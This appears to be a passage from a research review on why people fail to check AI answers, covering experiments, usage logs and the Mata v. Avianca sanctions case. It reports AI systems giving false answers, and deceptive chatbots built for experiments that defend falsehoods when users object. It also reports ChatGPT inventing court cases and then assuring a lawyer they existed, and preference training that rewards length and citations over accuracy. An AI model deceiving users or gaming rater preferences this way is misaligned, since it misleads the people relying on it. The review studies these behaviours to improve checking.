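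The highlighting worked by getting people to search again. Among people whose first search asked for the whole comparison at once, 15 of 31 with highlighting asked a meaningful follow-up question, compared with 2 of 19 without it. They were asking the same AI, so this was not checking in the strict sense. The follow-up questions helped because the researchers had set up the tool to give correct measurements from the second search onwards, whereas a real chatbot might have repeated its mistake.

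This display did much better than the coloured words that Villavicencio and colleagues tested. It marked only the measurements, which people needed for their decision, and used at most two colours. Spatharioti and colleagues found in pilot tests that schemes with more colours worked less well. People could also act on the warning immediately by typing another question.

People did not give higher ratings to the version that roughly doubled their chance of choosing the right car. They rated the search experience 4.2 without highlighting, 3.9 with red alone and 3.7 with both colours, though these differences could be due to chance. People who saw the highlighting were also more likely to complain about the lack of sources. A company that relied on user ratings would have had no reason to add the highlighting.

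### Why models write answers like this

User ratings also influence how models write. In Search Arena, a public website, a user typed a question, two unnamed AI models with web search answered it, and the user could vote for the better answer. Miroyan and colleagues collected more than 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes in about seven weeks in spring 2025. They analysed the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise choices into scores. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the chance that a user prefers the first is

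1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. The researchers then estimated how much each property of an answer adds to its score. The coefficient was 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, one that is longer by one unit on the researchers' standardised scale wins about 58% of the time. An answer that is one unit higher on the scale for citations wins about 55% of the time.

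For a sample of 800 conversations, a language model compared each cited page with the claim it was supposed to support. The coefficient was about 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. Users seem to have rewarded citations without much regard for the content of the cited pages, which is consistent with the experiment by Ding and colleagues, where people rarely looked at them.

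These are correlations, and some of the preference for length may be justified. A longer answer to a request for travel advice, for example, may be more useful. For purely factual questions, the length coefficient was less than half as large (0.156), so users did not simply want as many words as possible. Many of the questions also had no correct answer, and the researchers treat the votes as a record of what users liked, not of what was true.

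Developers use similar choices to train models. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. If people prefer accurate answers when they can recognise them, but also slightly prefer long answers with citations, the reward model will learn both preferences. The language model can then raise its score by making its answers more accurate or just longer, and making them longer is often easier.

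Kim and colleagues think chatbots probably explain their answers without being asked because people like detailed explanations and the models are trained on people's preferences. None of these experiments compared models trained with and without such ratings, so they don't show how much this training lengthens answers. Developers can also correct for the preference for longer answers, for example by subtracting the effect of length from the scores.

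If the account is right, answers look complete partly because earlier users did not check the answers they rated. A person who votes without opening the citations will give a false answer with five links the same credit as a true one, and the next model will learn from that vote. Miroyan and colleagues suggest combining users' preferences with separate measures of whether an answer is factual and supported by its citations. Training on both would reward a model less for adding links that nobody opens.

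## Experiments that vary the stakes and the effort of checking

In most experiments so far, participants lost little or nothing by accepting a wrong answer. Those who skipped a check may have trusted the AI, or they may just have thought the check wasn't worth the effort. To separate these explanations, researchers can vary the consequences of a mistake or the effort a check takes. Higher stakes and easier checks should lead more people to check if effort is stopping them, but should make little difference if they trust the AI blindly.

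The test is imperfect, because the checking rule implies that trusting people will also check when the stakes are high enough. Clara, who put the chance of error at 5%, would check the answer about the passport office if a mistake wasted more than 100 minutes of her time instead of 60, or if the check took less than 2.4 minutes instead of four. Only someone who is certain of an answer has no reason to check it, however high the stakes or quick the check. So a change in behaviour rules out complete certainty, but people could still be ignoring evidence about the particular answer when they decide how much to trust it.

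### Solving mazes with an AI

By 2022, researchers had repeatedly found that adding an explanation to an AI's suggestion did not reduce overreliance, and some blamed biases in human thinking. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues proposed in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people were choosing whether to check. In the earlier experiments, checking the explanation was often about as much work as doing the task alone. For example, if an AI answers a question about a passage and explains its answer, a person has to read the passage to check the explanation but can accept the answer with no work.

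To test this idea, researchers ran five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people who saw an explanation overrelied as much as people who saw only the AI's suggestion. On harder mazes, where using the explanation saved much more work, they overrelied less. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced overreliance further, and so did paying people more for a correct answer. In the last study, people valued an explanation at more money when the maze was hard and when the explanation was easy to follow.

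These results are good evidence that effort matters, but a maze is well suited to checking. Everything a person needs to check the exit is on the screen, and anyone can trace a path with a finger. But reading the explanation in the spironolactone answer, however carefully, would not reveal whether the regulator approved the drug. The maze studies also did not examine trust, so they don't show how much it contributed.

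### Paying people to admit that they don't know

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could answer, leave a question blank or write that they didn't know. Some had access to an AI, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it almost always got these questions wrong.

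In Study 1a, people could put each question to the live AI, which failed to respond to about 10% of requests. The later studies used wrong answers recorded from the AI. People in Studies 1b, 2 and 3 saw these answers only if they asked for them, while in Study 4 the answers appeared automatically. Some participants in Studies 2 to 4 earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for saying that they didn't know. The table gives shares of all questions.

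| | Said "I don't know", no AI | Said "I don't know", with AI | Answered correctly, no AI | Answered correctly, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Study 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Study 2, no payment for accuracy | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no payment for accuracy | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
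| Study 4, no payment for accuracy | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to the AI almost eliminated "I don't know" answers. It also made people miss some questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. In Study 2, without payment, average confidence rose from 30 out of 100 without the AI to 76 with it.

Payment led people to ask the AI for fewer answers, 4.5 out of six instead of 5.3 in Study 3, and they were right more often. They also said "I don't know" about six percentage points more often in Studies 3 and 4, where a reminder of the payment rule appeared beside every question. In Study 2, which stated the rule only at the start, that share hardly changed. Even with the reminders, people who had the AI said "I don't know" far less often than people without it. Under the payment rule, the average person in Study 3 would have lost about 36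 cents over the six questions with the AI, compared with 3 cents without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues gave people no source to check against and did not record whether anyone looked elsewhere. If payment had led many people to use a search engine, it should also have raised accuracy among those without the AI. It did so in Study 2 but not in Studies 3 and 4. In those two studies, the paid participants who did better with the AI probably chose their own memory or guess over the AI's answer.

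The researchers argue that participants were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was nearly always wrong. But participants could not have known this, since they saw no uncertainty display and nobody told them which answers were right. When the researchers put the questions to three better-known models, including ChatGPT-5.5, all three got a question about a character's car wrong but often answered the others correctly. A participant who used such a model every day could reasonably have expected a correct answer from this tool.

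People also had little reason to check, given how confident they were. In Study 2, those who had the AI and were paid for accuracy were about 74% confident in their answers. Correcting a wrong answer would have earned them 20 cents, so they would have expected to gain about 5 cents from a perfect check, which is 16 seconds' pay at $12 an hour. Saying "I don't know" would have taken no time, but a person who is 74% sure should expect to gain by answering. On these figures, people were misled by their confidence, and payment raised the cost of a mistake without reliably lowering that confidence when they answered with the AI.

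### Errors that people could find by thinking

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used questions that people could work out, unlike questions that depend on memory, such as the colour of a uniform. They studied what they call cognitive surrender, adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. They distinguish this from deliberately handing over part of a task, as people do with a calculator.

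Their participants answered seven trick questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. The right answer is five cents, but most people think of ten, which would make the bat alone cost $1.10. Participants could consult ChatGPT beside each question. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification in both cases.

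In the first experiment, 359 people answered questions in a laboratory. Those without the AI got 45.8% right. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than people without the AI (77% against 65%), and those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not reliably less confident.

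A second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per question, which made careful checking harder. They followed 72.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 74.6% for people without a time limit. If effort were the main obstacle to checking, the time limit should have raised that figure. Missed deadlines may have kept it down, since people under time pressure also followed fewer right answers. Or most people who consulted the AI may not have been checking its answers anyway, in which case a time limit would have had little effect on checking.

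In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among people without payment or feedback. They also followed more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. Both differences are what we would expect if people were examining the answers. By contrast, most of the warnings and hedges in earlier experiments made people reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

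The experiment combined payment with feedback, so we can't tell which of them helped. Payment makes a mistake more expensive, while feedback shows people that the AI has misled them, which should make them think errors are more likely. If feedback was the main reason people improved, the result shows that trust responds to experience. That would fit the simulated plant experiment, where operators became less complacent about alarms after experiencing missed ones. Even with both payment and feedback, people followed 58% of the wrong answers they received.

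In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, someone who scored one standard deviation higher on a questionnaire about trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. If one person followed 80% of wrong answers, someone with that higher score would follow roughly 93%. People who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers, but in the second experiment only trust predicted whether people followed the AI. People who enjoy effortful thinking consulted the AI less in the first experiment, but those who did consult it were not reliably better at resisting it.

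The link with trust supports the first reason users gave for not checking. But people filled in the questionnaire after answering the questions, so accepting the answers may have caused their trust, as it may have in the medical experiment. These experiments also measured reasoning more than checking against a source, because the researchers told online participants not to use outside aids.

### A source one click away

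In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) gave people a source and recorded whether they used it. The 917 participants answered three rounds of three questions about three topics, including the 2025 robbery at the Louvre. Each answer was in one of three videos on the same screen. Some people had only the videos, while others could also ask an AI that had processed them. For some participants, the AI was helpful in the first two rounds and then gave plausible false answers in the third.

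People without the AI watched the relevant part of the video before giving 75% of their answers. When the AI was available, they gave 42% of their answers after asking it and without opening a video. In the round where the AI gave false answers, people who had not watched the relevant part were right about 20% of the time. Average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 whether people had no AI, a helpful one or a deceptive one.

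Only a minority asked the AI and then watched the relevant part of the video. With videos shorter than a minute, people did this for 7.9% of answers when the AI was helpful and 15.7% when it was deceptive. With videos of up to about four minutes, the figures were 9.9% and 13.8%. False answers seem to have aroused some suspicion, even without a warning.

Few people went back to the video to check the AI's answer, and the video's length had little effect on how often they did. But they were more likely to skip long videos in the first place. In the deceptive round, people had skipped the relevant part for 45% of answers with short videos and 60% with long ones. Effort may therefore have mattered most at the start, when people chose between the video and the AI.

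People also relied on the AI more as the rounds went on. The share who asked it without watching the relevant part rose by about 15 percentage points with short videos and 17 with long ones. They may have come to trust it because its answers seemed right, or simply found it quicker. Because the researchers always put the false answers last, the experiment measures how people respond when a previously reliable AI begins to fail. Trusting such an AI is more understandable than trusting one that has been wrong half the time.

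Shortening a source can help people who consult it. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people judged facts about threatened animals, and one group saw only three relevant passages from the article. The shares of errors caught and correct facts rejected in this table were calculated from the group averages.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
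| Errors caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right facts rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Workload (0 to 20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Usefulness of the material (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

The passages made checking faster without making people miss more errors, but people also rejected more correct facts, perhaps because some passages left out the evidence. Both the passages and the AI explanation reduced the effort of checking, but the explanation also made a check much less likely to reveal a mistake.

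Accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups for simple facts, such as where a study took place, but for lists and summaries, people were more accurate with the full article than with the AI explanation. The experiment can't show whether people would choose to check, because the researchers excluded responses from participants who had hardly opened the material.

### Designs that interrupt, offer or point

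A designer can also make it harder to accept an answer without thinking, instead of paying people to be careful. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one with fewer. One design had people make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button.

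Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with two that showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. One of those two also gave the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever the AI was uncertain, so interruptions seem to help where displaying uncertainty alone may not. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from the interruptions. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the interruptions also reduced reliance on the AI's correct suggestions. The experiment shows that people can be made to think more, but it gave them no source to check, so thinking more was useful only if they knew enough to spot the error.

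In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested a button for verifying the answer. They gave 477 people an AI health assistant that supplied false information, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Some people had to click the button to continue, some could choose whether to click it, and some saw only an icon warning that the information might be wrong. The rest had no verification option.

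Nearly half of the people who had the option to verify the information did so, according to the Penn State University article *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). Only people who clicked a button came to trust the AI less, and a warning icon alone did not have this effect. Some people who chose to click may already have had doubts. The required button partly addresses this problem, because people in that group clicked whether or not they had doubts.

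Half is far more than in the video study, where people usually checked fewer than one answer in six. The button probably helped by letting people check with one click, but each person also had only one answer to check, and some of the claims were absurd. Even so, people found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. This suggests that both the style and the content of an answer affect how much people trust it.

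A third approach is to show people exactly where to look. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 26 creative professionals developed stories about climate change using an AI that quoted research documents. Each person used two versions of the tool, both with numbered badges that opened the source of a quote. One version also underlined each quote in green, yellow or red, depending on how closely it matched the source, and clicking on a quote opened the document at the right place.

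In the version with coloured underlines, people held the mouse over a citation an average of 21.4 times, compared with 3.5 in the version without them. This comparison is misleading because nearly all of the 21.4 were over the underlines themselves. The average for the numbered badges alone fell to about 1.2. People opened sources slightly more often with the underlines, 2.6 times instead of 1.8, but that difference could be due to chance. The clearest increase was in visits of less than 30 seconds, which rose from 0.35 to 1.31 per person.

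The colours seem to have directed attention to the right places. Among people who looked at both kinds, each yellow or red underline attracted more than three times as many mouse movements as each green one. The warnings were also accurate, since 79 of the 84 quotes marked yellow or red were wrong. But Xu and colleagues did not measure whether people noticed those errors. A quote that matches its source can also support a false claim if the source is wrong or the AI has misinterpreted it.

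### Which explanations survive

Effort explains part of the behaviour. Easier explanations reduced overreliance in the mazes, and more people turned to the AI when the videos were longer. But participants with access to an AI also reported high confidence, about 74 to 76 out of 100 for the film questions and 4.5 out of 5 for the videos, which makes them resemble Clara, who trusts the AI. If effort were the only obstacle, people who skipped a check should have remained doubtful, like Frank, who had little to lose.

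That supports the first reason users gave, that they trusted the AI. However, people rated their confidence after choosing an answer, and committing to it may have made them feel surer. Most of these experiments also had no uncertainty display, so participants had less reason to doubt the AI than the 21 people who did not check in the medical experiment.

For the same reason, these experiments are a limited test of blind trust. Blind trust poorly describes most people in the experiment with payment and feedback, who became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It also doesn't fit the extra attention people paid to red underlines. But people still followed 58% of wrong answers when mistakes cost them money and they had seen the AI fail, so some people's trust may have hardly changed. None of these researchers showed people different uncertainty scores for the same answer and asked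 how likely it was to be wrong.

None of these experiments varied how complete the answer looked, either. The sharp drop in "I don't know" responses fits the idea that people stop looking once they have an answer that seems complete. But confidence also rose sharply, which could explain the drop even if seeming complete had no separate effect.

People may also skip checking because they doubt it would help. Film questions that come without a source can't test this explanation. The doubt would sometimes be justified, since even the people who opened links in the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues usually gave the wrong answer when the AI was wrong.

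### Do people dislike designs that make them check?

Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the worst ratings to the interruptions that reduced overreliance most. They considered these interruptions more difficult, and liked and trusted them less.

People's ratings can also conflict with their results when nothing interrupts them. In the experiment on animal facts, people rated the AI explanation as more useful than the full article, although they caught far fewer errors with it. They may have been rating how quickly it let them finish. Since they never learned which errors they had missed, they had no reason to lower their ratings.

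But better checking need not be unpleasant. With passages from the article, people caught at least as many errors as with the full article, and reported a lower workload. The professionals who used coloured underlines also rated that version higher for trust (5.1 out of 7, up from 4.6) and ease of the task (5.4, up from 4.5). They reported somewhat less frustration and somewhat more information overload, though both differences could be due to chance. Nobody knows whether they found more errors, so their higher trust is not clearly a good thing.

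The difference seems to be whether a design adds work or removes it. People dislike being made to wait, but taking them straight to the relevant sentence saves some of the work of checking, so they can check more without enjoying the tool less. This comparison rests on different tasks and one very small study, and the sessions lasted an hour or less. Over weeks of use, people might get used to a delay, or stop noticing the colours.

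## Recorded behaviour: how often people check

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the questions and often put sources beside the answers. Records of everyday use cover people who asked their own questions and had their own reasons to care about the answers. However, researchers usually don't know which of these answers were wrong, so they can count how often people appeared to check but not how often people accepted an error.

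### What people write back to chatbots

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed two large collections of English-language conversations. One contains chats with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that users had shared publicly. The other contains chats from American ChatGPT users who had agreed to have them collected. They used a language model to identify 368,644 cases in which an answer made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's next message engaged with it.

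The model then sorted the replies by whether users carried on without visible doubt, questioned the answer by asking for evidence, reasons or confirmation ("Are you sure?"), or disputed it by saying it was wrong or proposing a different one. Users questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of the replies. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the model's "questioning" or "disputing" labels, but nobody measured how many such replies the model had missed.

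Biswas and Lin call the questioning replies "checking", but asking a chatbot for confirmation is not the same as comparing its answer with another source. The 28.7% is closer to a measure of voiced scepticism. The figure is valuable because researchers have rarely observed scepticism directly, but it is rough. A user who asks for reasons may just be curious, and one who disputes an answer may already have looked it up.

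Conversations also varied widely around the average. In the most sceptical tenth of the longer conversations, users questioned or disputed at least 71% of the answers they replied to. Conversations about technical problems were more likely to be in this group (14.0%) than conversations about writing (5.2%). One likely reason is that people who try a suggested fix soon find out whether it works, and can dispute the answer if it doesn't.

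Users were also more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the previous one (21.9%) than if they had accepted it (8.2%). When Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of the replies within each conversation, about four-fifths of this gap remained. Most of it therefore reflects differences between conversations, which could come from the user, the task or a chatbot that was making a lot of mistakes.

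### Hedges and appeals to authority

The closest thing to an uncertainty display in these chats is a hedging phrase, such as "may be". Users questioned hedged answers slightly more often. After adjusting for topic, answer length, model and other factors, the researchers found that the ratio of questioning replies to accepting ones was 1.10 times as high for hedged answers as for unhedged ones. If users question 12 unhedged answers for every 70 they accept, they would question about 13 hedged answers for every 70 they accept.

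An association this small is hard to interpret. Chatbots may hedge more on difficult questions, which users would ask more about anyway, so the hedges themselves may have had even less effect. But the way hedges were counted may also have hidden a larger effect. The software detected them by matching word patterns anywhere in the answer, and a reviewer judged about 28% of a small sample of its matches to be mistaken. A "may be" in the fourth paragraph is also a much weaker signal than an opening "I'm not sure, but", which prompted more reported web searches in the hedging experiment.

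In conversations about technical problems, users questioned hedged answers slightly more often than unhedged ones but disputed them less often, and the difference in disputes was larger. Users may see less reason to object to an answer that already includes a warning that it could be wrong. If so, hedging can reduce visible disagreement without increasing trust.

Many answers also sounded better sourced than they were. Phrases flagged as appeals to research, experts or reports appeared in 31.9% of the answers, and web addresses in 1.33%. The reviewer's sample suggests that about a third of the flagged phrases were not appeals to authority, which would lower their share to roughly 21%. The share of answers with web addresses is also uncertain, because the saved conversations may not include every source the user saw. In Perplexity's records, about 40% of the answers with citation-like wording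 had no source attached.

In the recorded conversations, users expressed doubt slightly more often after answers that sounded well sourced, and considerably more often after answers with web addresses. Experiments, by contrast, found that citations raise trust even when they are irrelevant. The extra doubt may have come from users who were already sceptical, had asked for sources and then kept asking questions. The conversations therefore don't show that links make people doubtful, but they also don't support the idea that mentioning "research" is enough to stop people questioning an answer.

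Overall, the features of an answer predicted the user's reply poorly. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a statistical model that used only these features scored 0.55, while one that used the topic, the type of request and the stage of the conversation scored 0.59. Users questioned or disputed a late 2024 version of GPT-4o 34.8% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a version of the older GPT-3.5. People may have given the newer model different tasks, but the amount of doubt users express clearly does not simply reflect how often a model is wrong.

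### What people click in Google's summaries

Clicking on a source is closer to a real check. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center studied what 900 American adults did after searching Google during March 2025. The participants belonged to a panel recruited to be as representative as possible, and had installed software that recorded the web pages they visited. They made 91,121 visits to Google search pages, and about 18% of their searches produced an AI summary.

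| Next action | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The 1% is probably too low an estimate of how often people check. The researchers counted only the first three cited sources, and they collected the summaries in April, when some may have differed from those people saw in March. More importantly, people can also check a summary against ordinary search results. Some of the 8% who clicked one may have been doing this, and others could have compared the summary with the short extracts on the results page without clicking anything. But some of the people who clicked a cited source may have wanted to read more about the subject rather than check the summary.

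Even so, the click rate is far below that in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, which fits the suspicion of Villavicencio and colleagues that people check less in everyday life. But the Google figures don't show that people were careless, because many everyday searches matter too little to be worth even a few seconds of checking.

The difference between 8% and 15% does not prove that the summaries stopped people from clicking. Someone who types the name of a shop wants to visit its website, and Google is less likely to summarise that search than a question. The difference remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length of the search, whether it was phrased as a question and whether it contained both a noun and a verb. But these features capture only part of what a person is looking for, and the researchers make no claim about cause.

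The adjustment also accounted for differences in people's clicking habits. Someone one standard deviation more inclined to click than the average panel member had about five times the average person's odds of clicking a result. For a short search, the odds of a click with a summary were roughly half those without one. Whether someone looks at a source may therefore depend more on habit than on the summary.

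Ending the session is even harder to interpret, because a browsing record doesn't show why someone stopped. Clara, who trusted the answer about the passport office, might close the browser at the same moment as Eva and Frank, who doubted it. So might someone who felt that the summary contained everything she needed, whether or not she had thought about its accuracy.

### Why 28.7% and 1% do not conflict

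The two figures are shares of different things, so the large gap between them does not necessarily reflect a difference in how sceptical people are. Biswas and Lin counted only answers to which the user replied, so their total leaves out answers that people read without replying. Chapekis and colleagues counted every visit to a page with a summary, including visits by people who left at once.

Suppose 1,000 people each read one AI answer, then 700 leave and 300 reply. If 86 of the replies question or dispute the answer, that is 28.7% of replies but only 8.6% of answers. If ten people also open a cited source, the click rate is 1%. None of these percentages is the share of people who checked the answer, because the 86 may not have looked anything up and some of the 700 may have left to check elsewhere.

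The table imagines that researchers had recorded the reader of the spironolactone answer in both ways.

| What she does next | Did she check? | In the chat record | In the browsing record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the AI "are you sure?" and accepts its reply | No | Questioned the answer | No click on a source |
| Opens a cited source, sees the error and tells the AI | Yes | Disputed the answer | Clicked a cited source |
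| Opens a cited source, misses the error and asks about doses | Yes | Accepted the answer | Clicked a cited source |
| Asks her pharmacist after closing the page | Yes | Left out | Ended the session |
| Believes the answer and closes the page | No | Left out | Ended the session |
| Doubts the answer but doesn't care enough to look it up | No | Left out | Ended the session |

The last three rows are identical in both records, although one of these readers checked the answer and the other two had opposite opinions of it. People also use the two products differently. Many Google searches are for a quick fact, while a chatbot conversation may be a long piece of work in which the user has to correct the AI to get anything useful.

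### Documents and programs

The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) examined whether people behave differently when the AI produces something that looks finished. The sample was 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges. Anthropic used its model Claude to record whether the user did each of 11 things, such as checking a fact. In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude had made what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool.

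| What the user did | Difference when Claude made an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several exchanges | +9.7 |
| Asked Claude to explain its reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |

The drops are small but surprising. Across the whole sample, people who refined their work were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as people who did not. Those who received an artifact refined their work more often but questioned the reasoning less, so the drops do not simply reflect less involvement.

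Anthropic suggests three explanations. People may treat work that looks finished as finished, which would match the second reason users gave in the medical experiment. Facts may matter less in these tasks, as when someone designs a page layout. People may also have checked the work outside the conversation, for instance by running a program or showing a draft to a colleague.

The third explanation would reverse the meaning of the result. Running a program is often a better check than asking Claude about it, so people who tested their programs could have checked more while appearing to check less. The largest drop could also have another cause. When people begin by stating their goal, the format and some examples, Claude is less likely to lack context, so they have less to point out later.

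To tell these possible reasons apart, researchers would have to give two similar groups of people the same content, one as a plain reply and the other as a polished document. In the closest experiments, adding explanations to otherwise identical answers made people much more satisfied but only slightly reduced how often they opened links.

### Students under observation

Laboratory studies are smaller, but the researchers know what participants were trying to do. For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to question nine AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and judge the accuracy of the answers. The researchers did not mention the references because they wanted to see whether students would use them unprompted.

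The students seldom checked the references. They checked ChatGPT's the most, moving the mouse over them about 22% of the time and clicking about 12% of the time. They rarely used the references of systems whose sources the researchers had rated as poor. Average satisfaction was nevertheless above 4 out of 5 for most of the systems. The low click rate is stronger evidence that people don't check than the Google study's, because these students had been asked to judge accuracy.

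Ouyang and Narechania suggest that the students relied on how plausible an answer seemed. That may be right, but students could judge some of the questions from memory, such as why leaves change colour in autumn. Another was whether renewable energy or carbon capture is more effective against climate change, which no single source could settle. The study shows that high satisfaction and little checking can occur together, but not that the satisfied students were the ones who skipped the references, and 12 students are too few to tell.

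A larger study, *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), recorded what 77 people did with answers that contained known errors. Participants had three kinds of task, with 15 minutes for each attempt: ranking items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarising an article about sneezing, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers instructed the chatbot to give plausible wrong information, such as false admission prices, and to defend it if anyone objected. They measured overreliance by how much of this misinformation ended up in people's work or, in the ranking task, by how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it.

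Software recorded every click, scroll, keystroke and paste. A program then cut the recordings into pieces of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar ones. The researchers looked for groups that were associated with unusually high or low overreliance and found five patterns.

| Behaviour | Higher overreliance | Lower overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (trip) | Pasted whole paragraphs, five or six times a minute, without editing | Pasted one to three times a minute, and sometimes edited the text |
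| Reading the task (article and trip) | No such pattern | Read the task carefully at the start |
| Consulting the chatbot (ranking) | Went back to its answer for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items alone |
| Editing (article) | Scrolled quickly and pasted long passages | Changed particular words and phrases |
| Hesitating (ranking) | Paused, then typed and rewrote questions to the chatbot | No such pattern |

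Some of these patterns are nearly the same as overreliance, since a person who pastes a paragraph without editing it will keep any errors it contains. The early reading is more informative because it happened before people had an answer to accept. People who had formed their own idea of the task may have been better able to notice when the chatbot's answer didn't fit.

The hesitation pattern, which covered nine people, is the most relevant to blind trust. Their trust was not completely blind, because they had doubts and raised them with the chatbot. One question was "But there is no air on the moon?", a sound objection to ranking matches highly. The chatbot defended its answer, and one participant who had argued with it reported that "it convinced me". These people overrelied on the chatbot because they took their doubts back to the system that had caused them.

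Liu and colleagues describe this as a failure to look for outside sources. That is a little unfair, since the ranking task was meant to test common sense without outside information. Participants could still have trusted their own knowledge that a match needs oxygen. Overreliance was also not simply a fixed trait, since one participant quoted as a heavy overrelier in the ranking task appears among the low overreliers in the article task, where they rewrote the chatbot's text.

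These recordings are far more detailed than a list of web pages, but the same keystrokes can have different motives. Someone who pastes a paragraph unread may trust the chatbot, be short of time or not care about an imaginary trip to Copenhagen. Liu and colleagues list time pressure and low motivation among the possible explanations. They asked people to describe their strategies in two sentences after each task, but acknowledge that the replies were often vague. Logs don't record motives, so researchers can learn about motives only by asking people, whose accounts may be wrong, or by changing one possible cause at a time.

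### A lawyer who asked the chatbot

A court case provides an unusually full record of one person failing to act on doubt. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) describes how two New York lawyers, representing Roberto Mata in his lawsuit against the airline Avianca, came to cite court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz did the research with ChatGPT, which he took to be "like a super search engine", and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document that cited them.

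Schwartz tried to check one decision, "Varghese", but couldn't find its full text. He submitted the case anyway, though it is unclear whether he searched before the first filing in March 2023 or before he prepared excerpts of the decisions for the court in April. He testified that he had never imagined ChatGPT could make up a case, and had thought "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed." By the time he prepared the excerpts, the airline's lawyers had told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases, and the judge had looked for them without success.

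At some point Schwartz asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case", and whether the other cases were fake. ChatGPT replied that they were real and that he could find them in the standard legal databases. Asking ChatGPT could not verify the cases, because the same system had invented them and would probably have given much the same reply whether or not they existed. His own search for the decision was a real check and gave the right result, but he explained that result away.

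If Schwartz's testimony is true, his trust was close to blind, because he continued to believe a particular answer despite strong evidence against it. But Castel, the judge, did not accept that account. He found that Schwartz had been aware of a "high probability" that Varghese and another case did not exist, and had "consciously avoided confirming that fact". If so, Schwartz may have been afraid to check, since after the first filing, discovering that the cases did not exist would also have exposed his own mistake.

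Even the question to ChatGPT has two explanations. In a sworn statement in May, Schwartz described the chatbot's reply as an assurance that had misled him. In June he said he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the truth, and that the false reply confirmed his suspicion. The text of the exchange is the same in both accounts, so it doesn't show whether he relied on the answer or recognised it as false.

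LoDuca, by contrast, trusted the text because a colleague of more than 25 years had written it. He read none of the cases before signing, and looked over the text mainly for "flow" and grammatical errors. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Even with the chat messages, the sworn statements and hours to question both men, the judge had to choose between conflicting accounts of what Schwartz had believed.

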